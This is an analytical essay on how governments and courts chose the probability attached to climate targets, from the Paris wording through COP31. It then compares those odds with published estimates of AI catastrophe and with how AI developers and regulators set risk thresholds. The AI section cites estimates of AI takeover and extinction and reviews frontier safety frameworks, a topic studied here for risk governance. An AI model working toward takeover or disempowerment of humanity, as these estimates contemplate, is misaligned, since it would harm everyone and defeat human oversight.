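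In 2015 the Paris Agreement changed "below" to "well below", with Article 2 committing countries to "holding the increase in global average temperature to well below 2°C" and to pursuing efforts to limit it to 1.5°C. When Schleussner, Ganti and colleagues (2022) worked out what this wording implies for emissions, in *An emission pathway classification reflecting the Paris Agreement climate objectives*, they had to choose the odds themselves.

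Read literally, these texts are stricter than any carbon budget, because a promise to hold warming below 2°C allows no chance of failure. No government could guarantee that, given how uncertain the climate's response is. But a 67 percent chance is far short of a guarantee, and the treaties don't specify what odds in that range governments intended.

### How "likely" became the working standard

The first calculations allowed a lower chance of staying below 2°C than "likely". The Copenhagen and Cancún texts both refer to the IPCC's 2007 assessment for the cuts the world needed to make. The strictest group of scenarios in that assessment would eventually lead to 2.0 to 2.4°C of warming if climate sensitivity matched the IPCC's best estimate. A world that followed them was therefore more likely than not to pass 2°C.

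Malte Meinshausen and colleagues published better figures in 2009, a few months before Copenhagen. They calculated that emitting 1,000 billion tonnes of CO2 between 2000 and 2050 would leave a 25 percent chance of passing 2°C, and that 1,440 billion tonnes would leave a 50 percent chance. Negotiators could have chosen among such odds, but they left the choice to modellers, who mostly settled on a 66 percent chance of staying below 2°C, the IPCC's threshold for "likely". The IPCC designed terms like "likely" to report how sure scientists are of their findings, and 66 percent doesn't mark any change in the harm from warming.

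Schleussner and colleagues confirm that people commonly read "below 2°C" as a likely chance of staying below it. They point out that the decision by which governments adopted the Paris Agreement compares countries' pledges with "least-cost 2°C scenarios", and that those scenarios had a likely chance of success. This is probably the closest that governments have come to jointly endorsing the one in three odds, and they did it by citing modelling, without stating the number.

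The IPCC also changed its method between assessments, grouping scenarios in 2014 by how much extra heat greenhouse gases would trap in 2100, and in 2018 and 2022 by their chance of staying below a given temperature. Schleussner and colleagues write that there is no objectively correct way to group scenarios and that every attempt involves value judgements. They trace the habit of judging 1.5°C pathways by their temperature in 2100 to modellers, who usually ended their runs in that year. The Paris Agreement's temperature goal does not mention 2100.

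Some government delegates have rejected a set of odds as too low at least once. Governments review the IPCC's reports before approving the summaries, and in 2018 some delegates objected that pathways that pass 1.5°C by a wide margin and return later are not compatible with the limit. Such pathways have at most a 33 percent chance of keeping peak warming below 1.5°C. The IPCC later changed the category's name from "high overshoot 1.5°C" to "return warming to 1.5°C".

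### From "below" to "well below"

Many countries never accepted 2°C as a safe limit. More than two thirds of the UNFCCC's members objected to it as the core of the long-term goal and preferred 1.5°C. According to Climate Analytics' *Briefing note on the report on the Structured Expert Dialogue* (2015), small island states and the least developed countries believed they needed the lower limit to survive. At their urging, governments agreed to review the 2°C goal between 2013 and 2015.

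During the review, IPCC scientists declined to say how much risk was acceptable. The UNFCCC's *Summary report on the third meeting of the structured expert dialogue* (2014) records that Chris Field, who co-chaired the IPCC's work on impacts, told governments that whether the goal was adequate depended on when impacts pass from "acceptable" to "unacceptable" at the local level. He said people would judge this by their own ethics, values and priorities. An expert also warned that even strong adaptation would leave some risk at 2°C, which could be a reason to aim lower.

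The review's final report, quoted in EcoEquity's *The 2C warming limit* (2015), went further and advised treating 2°C as a "defence line" rather than a "guardrail" up to which everyone would be safe. Climate Action Network's *Remember the Science* (2015), a campaigners' newsletter, reported that Saudi Arabia and others blocked an agreement to send these conclusions to the negotiators drafting the Paris Agreement. AirClim's *1.5°C target adequate for Paris agreement* argued that a defence line needs better odds than 66 percent and suggested at least 85 percent.

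Schleussner and colleagues argue that if "below 2°C" means a "likely" chance, the stronger phrase "well below 2°C" should mean the next step up in the IPCC's vocabulary, a "very likely" chance of at least 90 percent.

Schleussner and colleagues counted 343 pathways in the IPCC's C3 category, which have a better than 67 percent chance of staying below 2°C, and none reached 90 percent. Of the 114 pathways in the stricter C1 category, 58 did. If the Paris Agreement's goal requires a 90 percent chance of staying below 2°C, a carbon budget that gives a 67 percent chance does not meet it.

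The argument is reasonable, but "well below 2°C" can also mean a lower temperature with the same odds. Germany's Advisory Council on the Environment took this reading when it calculated a budget for a 67 percent chance of staying below 1.75°C. In the budget table by Forster and colleagues, 1.75°C at 67 percent allows roughly 470 billion tonnes, while 2°C at 90 percent allows 600 billion. The German reading is therefore stricter, although its stated odds look much worse.

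### The British rule of 2008

The Committee on Climate Change, which advises the British government on climate, set a separate limit on the risk of extreme warming in its first report, *Building a low-carbon economy* (2008). The committee recommended a global path on which emissions would fall by about half by 2050, because this would keep the central expectation for warming by 2100 as close to 2°C as possible and the risk of "extremely dangerous climate change" very low, "e.g. less than a 1% chance of 4°C temperature rise".

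The two parts have very different odds. A central expectation of 2°C means about a one in two chance of passing 2°C, while the committee wanted the chance of 4°C to be less than one in 100. The second part would have been unnecessary if the committee had cared only about the 2°C limit. The committee tolerated a much higher chance of a moderate failure than of a severe one, as one would expect if it took severity into account.

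The "e.g." leaves some doubt about whether 1 percent was a limit or only described what the path achieved. Presentation slides from the London School of Economics (LSE, 2011) suggest it was a limit, because they list both parts under the heading "Decision rule", with 4°C at a "very low level (less than 1%)". Parliament wrote the committee's recommended 80 percent cut in British emissions into law, but the law contains no odds for 2 or 4°C.

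Current policies leave about a 1 or 2 percent chance of passing 4°C this century, so the world is close to meeting the second part of the British rule but misses the first by a wide margin. But the rule only covered the period to 2100, and the chance of eventually passing 4°C could be several times higher.

This 1 percent is a better starting point than the 33 percent chance of missing 2°C for estimating how much risk of a severe climate outcome a public body was prepared to allow. Even 1 percent would overstate the committee's tolerance for catastrophe, because warming above 4°C would probably not be catastrophic in many cases.

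### Odds in court

In 2021 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court ruled on whether the national climate law allowed too many emissions. The German constitution requires the state to protect the natural foundations of life for future generations but sets no numerical limit. Parliament had written the Paris temperature goal into the climate law, and the judges treated that goal as parliament's interpretation of the duty.

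The judges needed a budget to compare Germany's emissions with a temperature limit. The Advisory Council had calculated one from the IPCC's global budgets. It gave Germany a share equal to its 1.1 percent of world population, which came to 6.7 billion tonnes from 2020 for a 67 percent chance of staying below 1.75°C. The law allowed a little over 6 billion tonnes by 2030. That would leave less than 1 billion, so Germany would have to reach zero emissions soon after 2030, which the judges thought unlikely.

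The judges nevertheless refused to strike down the law for exceeding the budget. The IPCC had estimated that uncertainty about the climate's response alone could raise or lower the global budget by 400 billion tonnes, when the whole budget for a 67 percent chance of staying within 1.5°C was only 420 billion. Because the uncertainty was so large, the judges would not use 6.7 billion tonnes as an exact benchmark, though they said lawmakers had to take it into account. Buser (2022), a lawyer at the Free University of Berlin, notes that this uncertainty limited what the court could order.

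According to its press release, *Constitutional complaints against the Federal Climate Change Act partially successful* (2021), the court found against the government on another ground, because the law lacked sufficient detail on cuts after 2030. Germany would emit so much before then that people in the 2030s would have to make very steep cuts, which would restrict their freedom. The judges never considered whether a 33 percent chance of passing 1.75°C was acceptable. They took the odds from the Advisory Council and left it mostly to parliament to assess the danger.

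A commentary in Social Europe criticises the IPCC budgets that the court relied on. It calls odds of 50 to 67 percent "highly unconvincing" for a legally binding target and concludes that emissions must reach zero well before 2040. The complaint has some force, since a state that plans for only a two in three chance of meeting a binding target has not fully honoured its obligation. But judges who reject 67 percent still have to choose another number, and neither the treaty nor the constitution specifies one.

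The same gap appeared three years later in the European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Verein KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz and Others v Switzerland* (2024). An association of more than 2,000 older Swiss women argued that their government was doing too little to protect them from climate change. The association estimated that Switzerland could emit another 440 million tonnes of CO2 for a 67 percent chance of limiting warming to 1.5°C, or 330 million for an 83 percent chance. Even under the country's new climate law, emissions would use up the larger budget by about 2034 and the smaller by about 2030.

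The judges reported both estimates without choosing between them. They ruled that Switzerland had violated the right to private and family life, partly because it had never quantified its emissions limits "through a carbon budget or otherwise". A government therefore has to quantify its limits, but in this part of the judgment the judges did not specify what odds those limits should provide.

The judgment does set a standard for how a government should decide. Officials must publish the relevant studies so that people can "assess the risk to which they are exposed", and must have a way to consider the views of those affected. Under roughly these conditions, someone could be said to have accepted a risk.

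### How cost shapes the choice

Economists who model climate policy usually treat the confidence level as a constraint. They fix the limit and the odds in advance, then have a computer search for the cheapest emissions path that satisfies both:

minimise cost, subject to P(peak warming ≤ 2°C) ≥ *p*.

Here *p* is the confidence level, for example 0.67. The model produces a path and its cost. It cannot show that 0.67 was the right value for *p*, because the calculation leaves out the harm from warming. A cost-benefit analysis would include that harm and derive the odds from it, but economists disagree too much about the economic damage for such an analysis to settle what the odds should be.

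Rerunning the model with a slightly higher *p* shows how much extra safety costs. The IPCC's 2022 assessment allows a rough estimate. Compared with a world that has no new climate policy and suffers no climate damage, its C3 pathways lower world output in 2050 by 1.3 to 2.7 percent, and its C1 pathways lower it by 2.6 to 4.2 percent. Moving from C3 to C1 therefore costs about 1.4 percent of output in 2050, or roughly half a year's growth, and lowers the chance of passing 2°C from 24 to 10 percent. Each percentage point costs about a thousandth of world output, and the move also reduces warming in all the other cases at no extra cost.

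Governments agreed on paper to pay that price, since the Paris Agreement commits them to pursue 1.5°C, but they have followed neither pathway. If they had considered the price and declined to pay it, their choice would have been some evidence of the risk they tolerate.

Cost has also shaped the odds less formally, by ruling out options before anyone compared them. The 2009 policy brief *Mitigating climate change through reductions in greenhouse gas emissions* recommended that global emissions in 2020 should not exceed 48 billion tonnes, and judged that cutting them much below 40 billion would be "politically unfeasible and probably prohibitively expensive". This excluded any odds that needed deeper cuts. The Committee on Climate Change expected its own path to cost Britain 1 to 2 percent of output in 2050, and its wish to get "as close to 2°C as possible" suggests it would have preferred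 a lower temperature if it had thought one achievable.

A target with stated odds also gives no guidance once it can no longer be met. Suppose governments follow a carbon budget that gives a 67 percent chance of staying within the temperature limit, then learn in 2045 that the climate is unusually sensitive and they are in the other third of cases. No emissions path now meets the target, and the target provides no basis for choosing between making a huge effort to limit the excess and giving up. People who care about the outcome would obviously keep trying, so the stated odds cannot fully describe what they are willing to accept.

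### The critics and their opponents

Governments said that warming must not exceed 2°C. In *Beyond 'Dangerous' Climate Change* (2011), an early and influential critique, the climate scientists Kevin Anderson and Alice Bows argued that in ordinary language this implies a very small chance of exceeding 2°C, and no more than about one in three even on a generous reading. Yet the global emissions paths behind British policy had a chance well above one in two. Anderson and Bows concluded that advisers had chosen odds that made the required cuts look compatible with economic growth, and that an honest reading of the target required far faster cuts in rich countries.

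Defenders of the British approach can argue that much better odds for 2°C were already out of reach, and that the limit on the chance of 4°C protected people from the worst outcomes. That is a fair defence of the policy, but it doesn't justify the wording. If a committee can offer only even odds, it can say so, and voters can then decide whether to pay for better ones.

In *Deadly Delays, Saving Opportunities* (2010), the philosopher Henry Shue argues that people should act without waiting for exact probabilities if three things are true: the possible loss is massive, scientists understand how it could happen and can see that the conditions for it are developing, and prevention does not cost too much. He thinks all three are true of climate change. In later work he adds that people who rely on future generations to remove CO2 from the air are gambling with someone else's safety. Those who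 gain from today's emissions will mostly be dead by the time the outcome is known.

The usual economic reply is that later generations will probably be much richer and better able to cope, so present generations should not pay any price to protect them. Poor countries have a stronger version of this reply. The Copenhagen Accord calls development and the eradication of poverty their "first and overriding priorities", and a family without electricity has a good claim to some of the remaining carbon budget. Both replies concern cost, Shue's third condition, and neither shows that future people have accepted the risk, which they cannot do.

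British actuaries have tried to replace the climate odds with the insurers' limit of a one in 200 chance of ruin per year. *Planetary Solvency* (2025), by the Institute and Faculty of Actuaries and the University of Exeter, uses this benchmark and argues that policymakers have accepted far more risk than most people realise. It warns that the world economy could lose half its output between 2070 and 2090.

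An actuary would first ask whether the world could survive the outcome that has a one in 200 chance. On the curve fitted to UNEP's odds, that outcome is about 4.1°C of warming this century under current policies. On a typical C3 pathway, it is slightly above 3°C. This is a better question than whether warming will stay below 2°C, because most of the catastrophic risk lies in the upper tail of the distribution.

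The standard itself transfers less well to climate. An insurer that falls short can raise capital or sell fewer policies within months, whereas governments cannot quickly remove CO2 from the air. Regulators also chose one in 200 for companies that can fail while their customers carry on. We might well want a stricter standard for a planet, but the insurers' rule doesn't show how much stricter it should be.

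### The new 1.5°C pathway

UNEP replaced its benchmark for 1.5°C in October 2026. In earlier gap reports, it had measured countries' pledges against pathways that exceed 1.5°C by less than 0.1°C or not at all. According to the summary of the 2026 report, reposted by Desdemona Despair, those pathways are no longer possible. The new benchmark has a 66 percent chance of limiting peak warming to 1.7 or 1.8°C, and about a 50 percent chance of returning to 1.5°C by 2100.

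Much of the new pathway's apparently large concession comes from how UNEP describes it. Interpolating between the IPCC's odds for 1.5 and 2°C suggests that a typical pathway in the old C1 category, despite its "1.5°C" label, had a 66 percent chance of peaking below about 1.7°C. If warming under the new pathway is about as uncertain as under the old one, its chance of staying below 2°C is 85 to 91 percent, which roughly meets the standard proposed by Schleussner and colleagues.

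The new pathway had a predecessor in UNEP's 2025 report. IIASA's *New climate pledges only slightly lower dangerous global warming projections* describes that earlier scenario, which limited the overshoot to about 0.3°C with a 66 percent chance. In 2026, a scenario of this kind became the official measure of progress.

Under countries' current pledges, including those that depend on outside support, emissions in 2035 would be 16 billion tonnes above the new pathway, compared with 25 billion tonnes above the old one. Over a third of the gap disappeared because governments had missed the old pathway for so long that UNEP stopped using it. But the new pathway requires steeper cuts until 2035, 5.7 percent a year compared with 5.0 percent under the old one, and the removal of about 320 billion tonnes of CO2 from the air this century.

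UNEP has denied that it accepts the added risk. Its separate September report, quoted in Eos' *The World Will Overshoot 1.5°C and Must Now Remove Carbon*, called overshoot "by no means an acceptable or preferred pathway" and "simply the best remaining option". Rachel Cleetus of the Union of Concerned Scientists told Al-Monitor that passing 1.5°C was "a monumental climate injustice" towards those who had contributed least to it. Climate Analytics' *UNEP climate overshoot report 'risks being call to apathy, not to arms'* (2026) objected that the September report barely mentioned phasing out fossil fuels and did not remind governments of their promises.

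### What COP31 agreed

Governments had a chance to respond at COP31, the UN climate summit in Antalya, Türkiye, in November 2026. According to Wright (2026), in *COP31 ends without Antalya pact. Time to rebuild trust*, they remained divided over how to deal with overshoot and ended the longest summit in the talks' history without an overall decision.

Accounts differ on who was to blame for the collapse of the proposed "Antalya pact" at COP31. Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026) reports that the EU, the UK and several vulnerable countries rejected the pact, which lacked clear references to curbing fossil fuels or increasing climate finance. *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision* (Chatterjee and Kung, 2026) blames the EU for insisting on fossil fuel language that more than 100 developing countries did not support. Chatterjee and Kung write for the Third World Network,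 which generally sides with developing countries.

Countries adopted decisions on climate finance, adaptation, technology and support for workers who lose jobs in the transition. They failed to agree on the programme for cutting emissions faster and on guidance for national pledges, and postponed both to the next summit. Outside the formal talks, about 80 countries backed a target of getting 35 percent of the world's final energy from electricity by 2035. None of the decisions Chatterjee and Kung list concerns the odds of staying below a given temperature.

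Vulnerable countries were divided over a plan to move away from fossil fuels. Some small island states and least developed countries joined the EU in demanding one, while others opposed it because they feared for their economies. Vulnerable countries therefore neither accepted nor refused the risk as a group.

### Tolerance, compromise or failure

The record can be read in three ways. Governments may tolerate the odds because they consider the risk acceptable. They may have wanted better odds and settled for what seemed affordable. Or they may have failed to do what they thought was worth doing, so the odds result from inaction and nobody chose them. Under each reading, we would expect governments to respond differently when circumstances change.

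| What happens | If governments tolerate the risk | If they compromised on cost | If they failed to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cutting emissions gets cheaper | They keep the same odds and save money | They aim for better odds | Emissions fall only where it pays |
| The danger proves greater | They cut faster to restore the odds | They cut somewhat faster | The odds get worse |
| Targets fall due | They mostly meet them | They mostly meet them | They often miss them |

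The second row counts heavily against tolerance. A government that had settled on even odds for 1.5°C would have tightened its plans as scientists reduced the carbon budget. Governments instead let the chance of avoiding 1.5°C fall until UNEP said it was gone. They also often miss their targets. Switzerland promised to cut emissions by 20 percent between 1990 and 2020, but its emissions from 2013 to 2020 averaged only about 11 percent below the 1990 level. Countries' latest pledges would lower global emissions by 11 to 15 percent by 2035, but UNEP's new pathway requires a 45 percent cut.

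Evidence on costs is more mixed. Renewable energy has become far cheaper since 2015 and projected warming has fallen, which is consistent with either compromise or failure. Yet the standard confidence level is still 66 percent, even though a higher one would probably cost less now than it would have then. In a rare direct test, Swiss voters rejected a stricter climate law in June 2021 and two years later approved a target of net-zero emissions by 2050. The government said voters had objected to the means in 2021, not the goal, which is consistent with people wanting less risk but disliking the cost.

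A country's emissions are weak evidence of how much risk it would choose for the world, because it controls only a small part of the problem. Defenders of the tolerance reading can reply that thirty years of failure is itself a choice, and better evidence than a signature. That would be persuasive if a single decision maker controlled all emissions. But suppose a cut costs Germany €1 billion and spares the world €10 billion in damage, of which 2 percent, or €200 million, falls in Germany. A government that looks only at its own costs will not make the cut on its own, even if it would gladly sign a treaty under which every country made one.

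The German court wrote that parliament may weaken its climate goal, but must do so openly so that the public can debate the change. Until then, parliament remains bound by the goal, even if it passes other laws that conflict with it. On this view, a government that misses a target has broken a commitment rather than adopted a looser one.

The usual odds of 50 and 67 percent are best explained as a compromise, and the much worse odds the world now faces as the result of failure. The British rule is the main case in which the odds reflect a judgment about what risk to tolerate. There, a public body considered a severe outcome, named a probability and recommended a policy to match.

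Better evidence could change this judgement. Minutes showing that ministers knew the odds of 3 or 4°C of warming and the cost of lowering them, and declined to pay, would support the view that people tolerated the risk. So would surveys in which people who understood the odds and the cost chose a carbon budget with a 67 percent chance of meeting the target over one with a 90 percent chance. If countries cut emissions much faster once a treaty bound their rivals to do the same, that would point to a failure to cooperate instead.

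Even then, the evidence would cover only those who took part in the choice. Most members of the UNFCCC asked for a 1.5°C limit before the Paris Agreement, and the island states among them said that their survival depended on it. They later signed a text that mentions both 1.5°C and 2°C, in negotiations where any agreement needed the consent of much larger emitters. Their signatures show that they preferred the agreement to none, but not that they accepted a one in three chance of passing 2°C.

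## Setting the climate odds beside AI risk

Current policies leave about a 20 percent chance of passing 3°C of warming this century. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, reports that in 2023 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano gave the same odds that most humans die within ten years of someone building AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete. Although the odds are the same, Christiano's scenario would probably kill far more people in ten years than 3°C of warming would in a century.

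To compare climate odds with AI odds fairly, we have to match four things:

1. the severity of the harm
2. the period in which it could happen
3. the people exposed to it
4. whether the figure covers the total risk or only the part that one actor adds.

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, describe similar steps for setting a numerical limit on AI risk. They found no good general guidance, so they reviewed the limits used in aviation, nuclear power, shipping and other industries.

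### How each mismatch distorts the result

The severity of the outcomes being compared usually makes the biggest difference. Ord puts the chance of existential catastrophe from climate change at one in 1,000, and from AI over the same hundred years at one in ten. His AI figure is lower than the one in three chance of missing 2°C, but 100 times his own climate figure. Swapping one climate figure for the other therefore changes the ratio by a factor of more than 300.

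Two figures can also share a label but refer to outcomes of different severity. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to comply with Californian and European law, counts the risk of a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage as "systemic". OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* reserves "severe harm" for thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Extinction today would mean 8.2 billion deaths, about 160 million times the 50-death threshold. One person's estimates can also vary with the outcome. Christiano gave 20 percent for most humans dying and 46 percent for humanity irreversibly damaging its future in the same ten years.

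Equal percentages can also cover different periods. A 20 percent chance over 74 years averages about 0.3 percent a year, while 20 percent over ten years averages 2.2 percent, about seven times as much. The choice of period also determines which harms count. Koessler and colleagues note that a 12-month limit would suit a company's business cycle but miss a biological weapon that takes several years to develop. Climate odds that stop at 2100 leave out later warming.

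Many regulators limit each person's risk of death to one in a million per year. If 8.2 billion people each faced that risk independently, about 8,200 would die every year. If instead everyone had a one in a million chance each year of dying together, each person's risk would be the same, but most years would pass without a death and one year could end humanity. Regulators therefore set separate limits for events that kill many people at once. They also have to decide what area a limit covers. American nuclear regulators consider the risk to individuals within one mile of a plant and to the wider population within 50 miles. Koessler and colleagues think a limit for AI may need no geographic boundary, because companies offer their systems worldwide.

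Climate odds describe the combined effect of every country's emissions, whereas a safety limit for an AI company usually covers one model. If a regulator used the one in three chance of missing 2°C as the limit for each company, and five companies each created an independent risk of that size, the chance of at least one disaster would be 1 − (2/3)⁵, or 87 percent. Similarly, a limit of one in a million per year for each nuclear plant allows a total risk of one in 2,500 per year across 400 plants.

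A figure can also cover only some causes of harm. American regulators used to allow a rocket launch to pose a risk of 30 in a million from each of debris, toxic gas and blast. They later replaced these limits with one of 100 in a million for all three combined. Someone who compared the old limit for debris with the new total would wrongly conclude that the rules had become three times looser.

For dangers that exist without AI, such as cyberattacks, Koessler and colleagues prefer to measure the increase that AI causes. They would express it in absolute terms, because 5 percent more deaths from heart attacks is far worse than 5 percent more from shark attacks. The size of the increase depends on the baseline. If rival companies would create a 10 percent risk anyway, and one company's model raises it to 10.1 percent, that company can report adding only 0.1 percentage points. Every rival can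 make the same calculation while the total stays above 10 percent. Koessler and colleagues warn that each company might then behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to.

### Estimates of AI catastrophe

Most public estimates of AI risk answer a question about "p(doom)". Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) notes that some people use the term to mean extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control over society. The estimates in the table come from that article and several others. Chatonsky reports the estimate of Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for work that made modern AI possible. *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don't understand the risks* (2025) quotes the heads of Anthropic and Google. Dahlgren's *Is AI safety the new climate change?* cites the safety researcher Buck Shlegeris.

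The table also includes a 2023 survey in which the research group AI Impacts asked AI researchers to estimate the chance that AI causes human extinction, or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, within 100 years. The median answer was 5 percent. The mean was about 14 percent, because a minority gave much higher odds.

| Who | Outcome | Period | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toby Ord | Existential catastrophe | 100 years | 10% |
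| AI researchers, survey median | Extinction or similar disempowerment | 100 years | 5% |
| Geoffrey Hinton | Extinction | 30 years | 10–20% |
| Paul Christiano | Most humans die | 10 years after powerful AI | 20% |
| Paul Christiano | Future irreversibly damaged | 10 years after powerful AI | 46% |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | Catastrophic harm to humanity | Not stated | 25% |
| Sundar Pichai, Google | "Doom" | Not stated | 10% |
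| Buck Shlegeris | AI takeover | Not stated | 40% |
| Roman Yampolskiy, AI safety researcher | "Doom" | Not stated | 99.99% |

The estimates differ partly because people disagree and partly because they are answering different questions. An AI takeover might not kill everyone, so a 40 percent chance of takeover is compatible with a much lower chance of extinction. Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher, told Axios that any number is a wild guess and that AI doom is far less likely than a nuclear holocaust.

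None of these people can test their estimates against past AI catastrophes, and several gave theirs offhand in interviews. Ord's estimate and the survey are the most useful for comparing with climate risk because both specify an outcome and a period. They are still judgements, as are Ord's and Halstead's estimates for climate change.

### How much AI risk developers and regulators allow

Aviation regulators state their limits as probabilities. In the United States, a failure that prevents an aircraft from flying and landing safely should happen no more than once in a billion flight hours. In 2024, Koessler and colleagues asked whether AI needed limits of this kind.

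They thought a limit fixed in advance would stop a company from estimating a risk and then deciding that the result was acceptable. A common unit such as expected deaths would also help companies treat cyberattacks and biological weapons consistently. But nobody could estimate the risks reliably, because there were few past incidents to learn from. A numerical limit would also reward companies for producing low estimates.

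They recommended a compromise. A company would first set a limit on risk, then model how its systems could cause harm and work out the level of capability at which the risk would exceed the limit. It would base most of its decisions on capability, which is easier to test than risk.

Developers have mostly adopted capability thresholds without the limit on risk that was supposed to justify them. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk, which they could define either by capability or by estimated risk. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* notes that capability thresholds can show that a harm is possible, but often don't account for how likely it is.

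European rules also leave the choice of limit to developers. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* is part of a voluntary code that companies can follow to comply with the EU's AI Act. Developers who sign up divide each major risk into measurable tiers based on what a model can do. They may add probability estimates but don't have to. They must include a safety margin, and may proceed with a model only if they judge its risks acceptable. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that companies decide for themselves how much risk is acceptable, but have to do so in advance. This prevents them from loosening the standard to fit a finished model.

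OpenAI estimates the probability and severity of harm for some risks, but uses capability tiers to decide whether to accept the risk that remains after safeguards. In its highest tier for cyberattacks, a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. As a precaution, the company has treated models as having reached a threshold when it could not rule out that they had.

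Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) covers the most severe harms, such as existential threats or the "fundamental destabilization of global systems". It recommends that developers of models with dangerous capabilities make "a strong argument" that these won't lead to catastrophe. Anthropic also promises to explain whether the benefits of its models justify the risks. These standards require judgement, and readers can't convert them into odds.

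Anthropic's earlier policy committed it to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. In February 2026 the company dropped the aim of keeping its own risk acceptable regardless of what rivals do. It argued that the world could become less safe if a careful developer paused while careless ones continued. It still promises to delay if it has a clear lead with a highly capable model and cannot make the strong argument. If the industry's total risk is high and Anthropic relies heavily on the argument that it adds little to that risk, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, must approve the decision.

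When developers judge a model by the risk it adds, the result depends on the baseline. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* lists developers who compare a new model with their own previous one, with rivals' models, with human performance or with an earlier state of the world. If each model is allowed to be slightly more dangerous than the last, total risk can keep rising without anyone deciding to accept it. Developers also have no agreed way to add up different risks, or to tell whether one unacceptable risk makes a whole model unacceptable. AI frameworks describe the harm but mostly leave out its odds. Climate policy has a different gap, since carbon budgets come with odds but don't state a level of harm.

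In *We could coexist with superintelligent AI*, Russell reasons that if people accept a one in ten million chance of a nuclear meltdown per year, the acceptable chance of extinction must be between one in 100 million and one in a billion. He concludes that AI systems are 100,000 to a million times too dangerous. Those figures are consistent with a 10 percent risk of extinction spread evenly over a century, or about one in 1,000 per year.

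Russell's tolerable probability for extinction is only ten to 100 times lower than for a meltdown, a small reduction given the difference in harm. If a meltdown killed 1,000 people and the tolerable probability fell in proportion to deaths, the limit for extinction would be about one in 80 trillion per year. Dutch nuclear regulators are stricter with large accidents, lowering the tolerable probability a hundredfold for every tenfold increase in deaths. Extending their rule to all of humanity gives a limit of about one in 70 billion trillion per year, which no developer could show that it had met. Shortform's summary of a podcast interview applies Russell's one in 100 million to "catastrophic outcomes" instead of extinction, which would be a much stricter limit because many catastrophes would leave survivors.

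### The climate figures and their AI counterparts

The table compares each climate figure only with AI figures for the same severity. The AI estimates are people's judgments of how large the risk is, while Russell's limit, converted to a risk per century, is the most he would allow.

| Climate figure | Period | Chance | AI estimate of the same severity | AI limit of the same severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
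| Missing 2°C on a 67% budget | Until warming peaks | 1 in 3 | None | None |
| Passing 3°C under current policies | To 2100 | 1 in 5 | None | None |
| Existential catastrophe, Ord | 100 years | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10 (Ord); 1 in 20 (survey median) | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 10 million (Russell, extinction only) |
| Existential catastrophe, Halstead | Not stated for war and other indirect risks | 1 in 100,000 | As above | As above |

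The first two rows have no AI counterpart. To fill the second, someone would have to estimate the chance that AI does as much harm by 2100 as 3°C of warming would. The estimates above are for far worse outcomes. OpenAI's thresholds of 50 or several thousand deaths are for much smaller harms and have no stated probability.

Only the existential rows allow a direct comparison. Ord's figures are the best matched, because he estimated both risks using the same definition and period. He puts the risk from AI at 100 times the risk from climate change. The survey median for AI is 50 times Ord's climate figure. Ord's AI estimate is 10,000 times Halstead's climate estimate, but this ratio is less reliable because it combines two people's judgements and Halstead gives no clear period.

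### Converting the odds to yearly risk

Many safety limits apply to a single year, so it is tempting to convert the climate odds as well. If the chance of an outcome is the same every year, and each year is independent of the others, then

yearly chance = 1 − (1 − total chance)^(1 ÷ years).

For the 20 percent chance of passing 3°C, this is 1 − 0.8^(1/74), or about 0.3 percent a year.

| Figure | Total | Average per year |
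|---|---|---|
| Passing 3°C under current policies | 20% over 74 years | 1 in 330 |
| Existential catastrophe from AI, Ord | 10% over 100 years | 1 in 950 |
| Existential catastrophe from climate, Ord | 0.1% over 100 years | 1 in 100,000 |

The arithmetic is correct, but the assumption behind it does not fit climate change. Much of the uncertainty about passing 3°C comes from a single unknown, how strongly the planet warms in response to emissions, and that does not change from year to year.

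If the chance of passing 3°C were 0.3 percent every year, it would add up to 7 percent by 2050. The real chance is close to zero, since the world will probably not have passed even 2°C by then. Nearly all of the 20 percent chance falls in the later decades of the century, so 0.3 percent a year is far too high for the near future and too low for the 2090s.

The yearly figure also leaves out what people can learn. If the risk depends on one unknown quantity, the climate's sensitivity, decades of further measurements would show whether it is unusually high, and governments could respond by cutting emissions faster. The yearly figure treats each year as an independent draw, so a world that reached 2060 without passing 3°C would still face an 11 percent chance of passing it over the next 40 years, and the past would offer no information about that risk.

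Part of the uncertainty about AI may have the same structure. In *Dissolving AI Risk*, Bates treats it as uncertainty about which kind of world we live in, and argues that we are more likely than not in one where the risk of catastrophe is below 3 percent. Bates calls this a radical claim, and it depends on the inputs to the model. But an average risk can hide very different possibilities. For example, a 75 percent chance of a world with a 1 percent risk and a 25 percent chance of one with a 37 percent risk average out to 10 percent.

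Freitas Groff (2023), in *AI Reference Classes*, separates yearly risks from those of one-time events, such as the creation of a new technology. If all of Ord's 10 percent fell within five years of the creation of a powerful new system, the risk would be about 2 percent a year in that period and almost nothing before or after. The yearly average of one in 950 would not match the risk in any actual year. It is therefore safer to compare total risks over the same period and keep yearly figures for recurring hazards, such as reactor accidents.

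### Laxer limits, stricter limits or a warning

Some people take the climate odds as a reason to hold AI to looser limits than one in a million. They usually imply the argument by asking why AI should meet a nuclear standard when climate policymakers accept a two in three chance of success, and it is hard to find an author who defends it in full. But the argument resembles an established method. Koessler and colleagues report that some regulators set limits by looking at the risks people already accept. British regulators considered everyday activities like driving, and American nuclear regulators compared nuclear power with coal, its main competitor.

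Applied to climate, this method can show at most that people tolerate the particular harm the odds describe. The case for looser AI limits would be stronger if it relied on AI's benefits, and it then wouldn't need the climate odds. Koessler and colleagues accept that greater benefits can justify a higher limit, and AI might bring very large ones.

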